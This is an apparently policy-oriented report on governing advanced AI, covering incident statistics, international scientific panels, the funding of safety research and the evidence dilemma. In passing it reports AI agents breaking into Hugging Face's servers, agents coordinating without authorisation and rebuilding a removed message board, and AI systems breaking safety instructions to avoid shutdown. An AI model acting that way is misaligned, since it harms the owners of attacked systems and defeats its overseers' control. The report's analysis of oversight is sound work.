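| Tasks given to AI agents | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents reported | 100 | 200 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Share of incidents that anyone detects | 25% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 400 | 400 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 40 | 10 |

Reports doubled, but the reported rate halved and the actual rate fell by three-quarters. The total still matters to the emergency services, who must handle 400 incidents in either year. A ministry that wants to know whether agents are becoming safer needs the rate, so it must ask companies how much people use their agents as well as what went wrong.

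Choosing what to divide by is also difficult. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but most of the runs may have had no route to the internet, in which case the models could not have attacked anyone. If, for example, only 600 runs had been connected, the rate among those would have been one in 100, which would be a better guide to agents that people deliberately connect to the internet.

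### From past failures to future systems

The Hugging Face case does show that AI agents can carry out in real systems the kind of attack they had completed in simulated ones, as OpenAI acknowledged. A lack of incidents supports much weaker conclusions. If a company sees no serious incident in 100,000 runs, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, provided the runs are independent and it would have noticed every incident. If it would notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, 10 million runs a year could produce 600 serious incidents.

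These limits apply only to the systems and conditions that the company observed. A more capable model may fail in a new way, so treating the worst case so far as the worst possible would repeat the Lucretius problem. A known weakness can also return by another route. According to Küsters, OpenAI removed the agents' message board and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. Investigators who classify incidents only by technical flaw would list these as two separate problems. If they also record the behaviour, here unauthorised coordination between agents, testers can look for it in the next model wherever it appears.

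Incident records also overrepresent conspicuous failures. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from the attack, and at OpenAI unusually heavy traffic caused the outage that exposed the agents. A system that did the same work in fewer steps might have gone unnoticed at both companies.

Companies can partly estimate how many incidents they are missing by searching in two independent ways. Suppose automatic alarms find 40 incidents, a separate review of the logs finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The review caught 12 of the 40 incidents the alarms found, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two searches found 58 between them, which would leave about 42 undetected. But an agent that can hide from the alarms can probably hide from the reviewers too, in which case the true number is higher.

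## International scientific panels

An international scientific panel is a group of experts who read all the available studies, judge how far each applies, and tell governments what is known and what is still disputed. Without such a review, an official who wants to know whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology could find a study to support almost any policy. In one trial, AI models made no clear difference to laboratory work, and in another they more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks.

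Part of a panel's value is statistical. Suppose 20 teams look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to find it by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a lobbyist can then quote that team. A panel that reads all 20 studies will see that most found nothing, provided the teams published their results.

Panels can also report how far experts agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades the amount of evidence and the level of agreement separately. Low agreement despite plentiful evidence suggests that experts interpret the same data differently, so more of the same data may not help. When evidence is thin, high agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. Governments that accept a panel's account of the facts can focus their negotiations on what to do.

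### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific report on AI. Britain commissioned it, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, both under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, which went through four stages:

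1. A writing team of more than 30 people drafted the sections.
2. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
3. A combined draft went to government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
4. The writers decided which comments to accept.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel gives only technical feedback, and the report's independent writers have full discretion over its content, so no government can veto a sentence. The writers make no policy recommendations, which lets a government accept the evidence while opposing a particular law. But no government has to endorse the text either. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States,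 where most of the leading developers are, although some of the writers were researchers at American universities.

The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope, covering only risks that arise from the most capable systems. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel.

In autumn 2025 the team published two shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had gone from a novelty to an everyday tool within months of the first edition. The other update covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in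 2025, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

### What the 2026 edition said about 2030

Bengio and colleagues concluded that computing power, data and training methods could all keep growing exponentially until about 2030. They used four scenarios from the OECD instead of predicting what this growth would produce, and called all four plausible without giving any of them a probability.

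| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

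Progress continued in 2026. By November the best models' time horizon, at 50% success, had reached about a working week. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the first scenario describes. If the recent trend holds, the horizon will pass a working month in mid-2027. However, the third scenario covers far more than the software tasks that METR measures.

AI progress soon outpaced the edition's projection. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks of several hours by 2027. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, three months after the edition came out. The trend implied that reaching this length would take about 18 months from the December 2025 cut-off for evidence, but it took about five.

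The first Key Update contained a hint of this. In it, Bengio and colleagues reported that the horizon at 50% success had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling at least every four and a half months. Two measurements were weak grounds for abandoning a six-year trend, but a second projection at the faster rate would have taken one sentence and shown officials how much the projection depended on the choice of rate.

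The edition lists three main gaps in the evidence on future capabilities:

- Researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain a particular ability, or what a test score means for real work.
- They know little about how far shortages of data, energy, chips or money could slow progress.
- They have hardly any measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development.

METR's study of Anthropic has since begun to fill the last gap, though much of its best evidence is secret.

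The widely reviewed text by Bengio and colleagues contains a slip in its projection of computing needs. It cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, then says that at the upper end of current estimates, models could need 10 to 100 times less by 2030. A factor of 6 a year comes to about 1,300 over four years. The published range fits a yearly factor of 2 or 3, so a ministry that relied on it would overestimate how much computing power dangerous capabilities might require.

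### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 to fulfil a commitment governments had made at a summit the year before. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government objected strongly.

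The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, with "thematic briefs" in between. It is not allowed to cover military AI, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce a preliminary report for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The report covers a much wider range of topics than the International AI Safety Report, including children's safety, farming and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. It also lists seven areas in which science can't yet support firm conclusions,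 including how far AI has raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic and whether the 40 or more kinds of governance measure now in use work.

The panel released the report on 1 July. Its summary cited laboratory evidence of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Eight days later, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The panel published its first thematic brief, which covered that breach, on 21 September, two months after OpenAI identified its models as the source. A brief on how countries can build their own AI expertise followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

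### The EU panel and its alerts

Under the AI Act, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when it thinks a model belongs in the "systemic risk" class, whose developers have extra duties. The alert has to set out the facts and the reasons.

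The Commission decides whether to act on an alert. It may ask the developer for documents or test the model, and if it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. An alert goes to an office with legal powers, whereas the other panels can only publish their findings and hope that a government acts.

### How the AI panels differ from the IPCC

| | Who approves the text | Usual cycle | Evidence |
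|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | A year, with shorter updates | Published research, plus some commissioned forecasts and scenarios |
| UN panel | Its 40 members | A year, with briefs | Existing research |
| EU panel | Its own experts | None for alerts | Research, plus information the Commission can demand from developers |
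| IPCC | Scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries | Six to seven years | Published research, with temperature records from the 19th century onwards |

Government approval is the most disputed difference. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the UN panel ran, and that richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

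IPCC delegates go through each summary line by line and must reach consensus, so a minister can't easily dismiss a finding that their own delegation accepted. But the process is slow, and a single government can hold out for weaker wording. If the UN panel had followed the same rule, the United States, which voted against appointing its members, could have blocked any sentence in the summary. Independence was probably the better choice for a panel with three months to write its first report, although it lets governments ignore the result more easily.

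The climate panel's evidence also stays useful for longer. The physics of the atmosphere has not changed since 1950, so a temperature reading from that year is still useful, and each new IPCC report adds to the last. METR's record of AI time horizons starts only in 2019. Developers replace their models within months, and a finding about an old model may not hold for its successor.

### The arithmetic of reporting cycles

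If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, it grows about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)) between one annual report and the next.

| Time between reports | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
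| 6 years | About a million-fold | About 1,250-fold |

No one should expect either trend to last six years, but the bottom row shows why an AI panel can't copy the IPCC's timetable.

Readers also rely on an annual report until the next one appears. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, officials who consult the current one just before then will be using evidence at least 14 months old. Task length would grow about 15-fold in those 14 months, but only 1.5-fold in the two months between the cut-off and publication, so publishing more often would help much more than editing faster.

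Monthly reports have their own weakness, because a month's progress can be smaller than the error in measuring it. At the fastest rate in the table, the time horizon grows by about 21% in a month, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. If a panel announced a new trend every month, it would mostly be reporting measurement error. Monthly publication suits facts that need little interpretation, such as which model has passed which test, or what a fixed group of forecasters now expects.

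Reports prompted by an event can be faster still. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief about Hugging Face about eight months before its next annual report, which is due in May 2027 according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version" when outside investigators had examined only 18 days of the agents' activity. Events also draw attention to conspicuous failures, so a panel that reported only on events would neglect slow or hidden ones.

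A panel could state on every brief who had reviewed it, then record in its annual report which claims from each brief had held up. This would slow the panel only a little, and governments would learn how far to trust the next brief.

### Criticisms and replies

The panels overlap in membership and sources. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition. The UN report also cites that edition for several of its main claims, including the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Agreement between the two reports is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

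However, 37 of the UN panel's 40 members are not on the contributor list for writers and senior advisers, and the two reports differ in scope and political backing. Some duplication is also useful. The first Key Update put the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at about 10% at the start of 2025, while the UN panel gives 19% for January of that year. The difference may come from the choice of questions or testers, but an official with only one report would not know about it. Shared leadership is harder to defend, though governments could choose different people to lead the two bodies when the current terms end.

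Consensus can also hide an important minority view. Suppose 36 members of a panel put the chance of a disaster at 1% and four put it at 30%. The median is 1%, and the panel might truthfully report that most members think a disaster very unlikely. The average is 3.9%, so a government that weighed every member equally would expect almost four times as much loss as the median implies. The four may be wrong, but the panel should tell ministers why they disagree.

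Both panels say they report disagreement, and the International AI Safety Report often does, for instance on whether AI will greatly accelerate AI research. Its advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to change society slowly. But neither panel publishes its members' individual estimates. An anonymous table of these estimates, with the reasons for each, would preserve minority views without delaying agreement on the main text.

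Wording that a panel agrees on can still be biased. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, and fears that laws based on the panel's report will repeat the omission. The criticism is fair for the definition but less fair for the whole report, which states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

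The most serious problem is that panels depend on what companies disclose. The UN panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms. Their presence may improve the panel's technical knowledge, but it doesn't give the panel a right to see company data. Adding reviewers can't make up for missing data, because they would all be reading the same published results.

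The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work and gives good reasons. Confidentiality rules would limit what the panel could publish, so it might not be able to share everything it learned with other governments. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report have no equivalent power. They could at least mark which findings rest only on a company's own account, so that a testing institute with access to the model would know which to check first.

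## Funding and organising the research

The scientific panels review research that others have paid for. A government can employ researchers in its own institute, offer grants to anyone with a good proposal, use the work of nonprofits that raise their own money, or keep a small foresight unit that works for every ministry. Most of the examples below are British because Britain has a research institute, a grant programme and a foresight unit of this kind, and publishes a fair amount about them.

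| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Access to unreleased models | Speed | If ministers or donors change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute in government (AISI) | Its staff, within aims that ministers set | Yes, when companies agree | Days to months | May lose its department, aims or budget |
| Open grants (the Alignment Project) | Funders choose the topic, applicants propose the projects | None promised | About seven months from launch to awards | Existing projects can finish, but no new round may open |
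| Independent nonprofit (METR) | Its staff, as far as access allows | Sometimes deep, on terms agreed with the company | Weeks to months | Has to find other donors |
| Foresight unit for all ministries (GO-Science) | The unit and the ministries it serves | None of its own | Months | Usually survives, but may lose its audience |

### An institute inside government

In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, published its research budgets to 2030. It gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain its current work (DSIT, 2025). If inflation runs at 2%, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. In the same plan, the department gave the Met Office, which forecasts the weather, £327 million for 2026/27.

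AISI's prospects have since improved. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, equal to half of the £240 million planned for the four years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

An institute of this kind can get a warning to the top of government very quickly. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. The transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the institute's warning that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be accelerating development. A university researcher with the same finding would probably have waited much longer for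 a hearing.

Being close to ministers also exposes AISI to their reorganisations. In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up AISI's parent department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI now belongs to the same office as a new AI Taskforce, which is meant to promote growth and spread AI through public services. AISI may therefore have to advise delay while working alongside a team with strong reasons to want speed. In September AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from that full-time job for personal reasons and became vice-chair. The extra £120 million came a month later, so AISI survived both changes, though it had little control over the reorganisation.

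Companies show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI's assessment differs from a company's. It lists the lack of a legal right of access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. More money would not close that gap, because companies could still refuse access to a larger institute.

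### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside researchers. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and stay under human control.

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, as it announced in the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The first funders included AISI itself, its Canadian counterpart, two British public research funders (UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The government's grant notice, also called *The Alignment Project*, set out a brisk timetable:

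1. Researchers had six weeks, until 10 September, to send a short proposal.
2. AISI would draw up a shortlist within a week.
3. Each shortlisted team would work with an AISI adviser for four weeks and submit a full application by 15 October.
4. AISI would decide between 5 and 19 November.

AISI announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date and almost seven months after the launch, though some winners may have heard earlier. The length of cyber task that models could complete would have grown about 2.7-fold between launch and announcement, based on the doubling time AISI published that month. The delay matters little for a mathematical project that may take years, but a grant for testing a particular model would have been out of date before the work began.

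Demand for funding in the first round was much greater than the money available, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Stage | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | More than 800 | 100% |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | Under 13% |
| Awarded a grant | 60 | Under 8% |

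AISI judged the first proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full applications.

By the time of the awards, the fund had grown by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy also joined. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's February announcement describes £27 million as the total available, but its page *The Alignment Project* describes that sum as already awarded.

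Open grants bring in researchers a testing institute would be unlikely to hire. One winning team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make training outcomes more predictable by using an optimisation method that follows a known probability distribution. Both projects could prove useful for systems not yet built, but neither will guide ministers' decisions in the near term. An institute with a new model to test every few weeks will be tempted to postpone such work.

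In February AISI said applications for the next round would open that summer. According to a later notice on the programme's website, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out had spent weeks improving their proposals with AISI's help, and would have been obvious candidates for a second round. A researcher deciding whether to move into the field, or a university deciding whether to create a post, needs to know that there will be money in three years' time, and one large round followed by an uncertain gap doesn't give them that assurance.

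### Nonprofits and foresight units

A nonprofit can choose questions that no minister has asked and publish answers that ministers dislike, but it depends on donors. RAND funded its review of AI forecasting from its own income and philanthropic gifts. It publishes a list of donors and states that they have no influence over its findings. Readers have to take that statement on trust, but they can check the list for AI companies.

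Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also want several kinds of institution, such as universities, civil society groups and governments, to check influential forecasts, so that the work continues if one drops out. Funding several institutions costs more than funding a single centre, and some of their work will overlap, but two teams that make the same measurement can find each other's mistakes.

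A foresight unit that serves all ministries, such as GO-Science, can study how one development would affect health, transport and employment together, which a testing institute would struggle to do. GO-Science had to work with AISI on its 2026 scenarios to get the technical knowledge. Its other partner was the technology ministry. The government announced that ministry's break-up the month after the scenarios came out, but GO-Science carried on. The risk for such a unit is that its work goes to every ministry without any of them having to respond.

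### What other governments spend

Other governments have set aside much less than Britain for comparable bodies. The US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute in its 2024 spending law. Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own institute in its 2024 budget. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

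AISI's £60 million a year is several times any of these, but the figures come from different years and cover different things. The American figure excludes work by the national laboratories and intelligence agencies, and the European one excludes the AI Office's own staff. A change of government can also alter an institute's role. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete.

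### Should AI companies pay for research on their own products?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, enough for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant size.

There is a fair argument for accepting money from AI companies. They create the risks and profit from the products, so it seems wrong for taxpayers to bear the whole cost of research on making them safe. AISI, rather than OpenAI, selects the teams that the Alignment Project funds. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its contribution would only increase the number of vetted teams that AISI could support. The fund's priority questions were also public seven months before OpenAI joined.

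A donor can influence research without choosing projects, however. The Alignment Project has two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. A proposal to study whether, or how fast, companies should build such systems would fit neither. This focus suits AI companies, and Anthropic was among the funders from the start. But it is poor evidence of influence, because the problem is real and unsolved, and the focus also suits many researchers with no ties to a company. The more plausible worry is that officials at AISI, which tests OpenAI's models, will have a reason to be tactful about the results if they hope for another donation from the company.

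Personal connections raise the same worry. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, one of the fund's public backers, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions.

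A milder case involves LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero won one of the grants, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) names Bengio among the advisers who guide the project's research focus. Nothing suggests that he had a say in that award, and such overlaps will always occur in a small field. AISI could settle the matter by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

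One practical test is whether the work could continue if the donor left. The Alignment Project could, because it would still have had about £21 million without OpenAI. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab looks more dependent on its donors. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits can't pay salaries or buy a competitor's product, and scientists who design their methods around two companies' models may find it expensive to switch.

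A compulsory levy on AI developers would let them fund the research without giving them much influence over it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded this way by the firms it regulates, which can't withhold the money because they dislike a decision. The levy would need a law, and it would be awkward to work out how to charge companies based abroad.

### Access on the company's terms

Companies also control access to their internal AI tools, which money can't easily replace. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what it called "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

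Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team seems not to have been operationally independent in the everyday sense, since it was working on Anthropic's equipment, which Anthropic could presumably take back.

Two METR publications, released 16 days apart, show how the terms affected what the public learned. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under the older terms, and published its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research under the newer ones.

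| | Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | Study of AI research speed, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication, redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic suggested only small changes of wording to the first document, although it had more power over that one than over the second. It removed a great deal from the second, probably because METR by then knew far more that a competitor would want. If METR had not been free to disclose the redactions, readers would not have known how much of the argument was missing.

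In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. This is useful evidence that evaluators can publicly disagree with the companies that give them access. But it's only one case, and outsiders can't see the disagreements that an evaluator decides not to press for fear of losing access.

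METR was probably right to accept. Its staff would have been more independent if they had stayed outside, but they would have learned much less.

The better remedy is to stop relying on the company's permission. A law could let AISI see the unredacted version of any such study, or let a public body choose the evaluator, so that a company couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet repeat most of METR's study.

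### How the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on new technologies. The OTA had a governing board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Over about two decades it produced some 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to electronic surveillance.

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising smaller government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start cutting. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that budget. Critics complained that its studies often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other agencies did similar work. Some Republicans fought to keep it, including Amo Houghton of New York, but Congress ended its funding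 and it closed in September 1995.

Congress closed OTA by ending its funding, despite the office's balanced board and a 1972 founding act that Congress has never repealed. Congress was OTA's only customer and only significant source of money, and it renewed that money one year at a time. OTA's work was also easy to undervalue, because a study that helps Congress avoid a mistake produces no visible result. Congress's audit office set up a technology assessment team in 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, when OTA's staff had long since dispersed.

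### What a study is worth

Economists can put a figure on such work by estimating its *value of information*, which is how much the work can be expected to improve a decision. Even an interesting study has a value of zero in this sense if it could not change any decision.

Suppose a study costs £2 million and has a 10% chance of improving a decision by £50 million. Its expected benefit is £5 million, or £3 million after subtracting its cost. The study would be worth funding as long as the chance was above 4%.

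The 10% is the product of several chances. The study might have a 40% chance of finding something important, a 50% chance of finishing before the decision, and a 50% chance of persuading ministers. If the chance of persuading ministers were only 10%, the overall chance would fall to 2% and the study would be worth £1 million, half its cost. Good access to ministers can therefore be worth as much as better research.

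The inputs are mostly guesses for risks from systems that do not yet exist. The table shows a study's value, before subtracting its cost, under different guesses.

| Chance of improving the decision | Improvement of £5 million | Improvement of £50 million | Improvement of £500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.05 million | £0.5 million | £5 million |
| 4% | £0.2 million | £2 million | £20 million |
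| 10% | £0.5 million | £5 million | £50 million |

The highest estimate of a study's value is a thousand times the lowest, and reasonable people could defend either. Few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their dates, so nobody has a record from which to estimate the chance that a study will improve a decision. The size of the improvement depends on how much harm disasters that have never happened would do. A study may mislead officials into a worse decision, which should count against it, or report something that a company would have announced a month later. A published study can also help other countries, but one ministry's calculation leaves out those gains.

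The calculation also values each study separately, but much of the benefit of a permanent team is that it can answer questions nobody has thought of yet. AISI could examine new models in 2026 because it had spent three years hiring people and building tests.

Even good research can go a long time without visible results. Ten independent studies like the one above would cost £20 million and have an expected value of £50 million. The chance that none of them improves a decision is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A new minister who saw £20 million spent and no decisions improved might well close the programme.

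### Money and records that outlast a minister

Staggered multi-year grants give research some protection against funding cuts. If a programme makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year, two-thirds of the work will still be running a year after a minister stops all new awards, and a third the year after that, so the next minister has something to rebuild from. Funders can also open grant rounds more often. With one round a year and seven months from launch to award, a researcher with a new idea waits about 13 months on average. Quarterly rounds would cut that to between eight and nine months, even if AISI took just as long over each one.

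Some of the research budget should be held in reserve for studying unexpected events. Reserving a tenth of AISI's £60 million, for example, would provide £6 million, enough for three £2 million studies of something like the Hugging Face breach. Finance ministries tend to take back unused money, so the rules should release whatever remains in the reserve to planned work late in the financial year. DSIT's budget plan allowed officials to move money between years and programmes, but this also let them take money from programmes that seemed to be delivering little, as foresight programmes often do.

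Good records make it easier for a new team to take over. For each study, the team should record the question, the decision it was meant to inform, the evidence, and what officials did with it. When AISI changed departments and its chief technology officer stepped back within about two months, newcomers would have been able to learn from such a file why their predecessors believed what they did. To preserve confidential evidence, a funder could require that a complete copy go to a government archive, with a fixed date for deciding which redactions are still needed.

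Each study should also include predictions with probabilities and dates. AISI's expectation that its hardest cyber test would last had neither, so nobody can score it. Ten studies a year with ten predictions each would produce 100 predictions, but one disappointing year would still be a poor reason to stop a team's funding. If a perfectly calibrated team gave 100 independent events a 20% chance each, anywhere from about 12 to 28 of them could easily happen.

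## When a warning should change policy

A minister who receives a warning about a future AI system has to decide whether to act on it or ask for firmer evidence, a choice called the *evidence dilemma*. Acting too early may produce a weak or misdirected rule that is hard to remove, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm the government could have prevented. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) takes the term from the *International AI Safety Report* and concludes that governments should neither wait for proof of every risk nor restrict AI broadly on speculation.

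The *Collingridge dilemma* is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI models released for download are an extreme case. A developer can keep a model private for as long as it likes, but once it publishes the model, it can't recall the copies, even if somebody finds a dangerous use a month later.

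### The case for acting early

The argument for acting on foresight has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm within a few years.
2. Proof will come too late to prevent much of that harm.
3. Waiting will cost more than acting early.
4. Foresight is good enough to guide the choice of action.
5. So governments should act on some warnings before they have proof.

The first premise is only that severe harm is possible. It is well supported for cyberattacks, since AI models have taken over a hardened test network and AI agents have broken into a real company. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed, and experts disagree most about whether people could lose control of AI altogether.

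The second premise depends on the kind of harm. Fraud builds up gradually, so officials can count the victims and tighten the rules as they go, but a catastrophe may come after a long run of good results. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986, an example used in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). With 95% confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28%. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, but they couldn't prove that the launch would fail.

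People often defend the third premise by comparing the mistakes of preparing too late and too early. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If the transformation happens in 2050 instead, governments that prepared in the 2020s will merely have built their testing laboratories early.

That comparison works for laboratories but not for restrictions. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour established companies, obstruct open-source developers and hold back AI tools that defenders need. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. The comparison can also justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster.

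### Are the probabilities good enough?

The best-known objection to the fourth premise comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that putting a number on speculation makes it look like knowledge. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Nobody has comparable records or theory for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgment.

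The forecasting record partly supports them. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and the groups' accuracy on short-term questions didn't show which one to trust.

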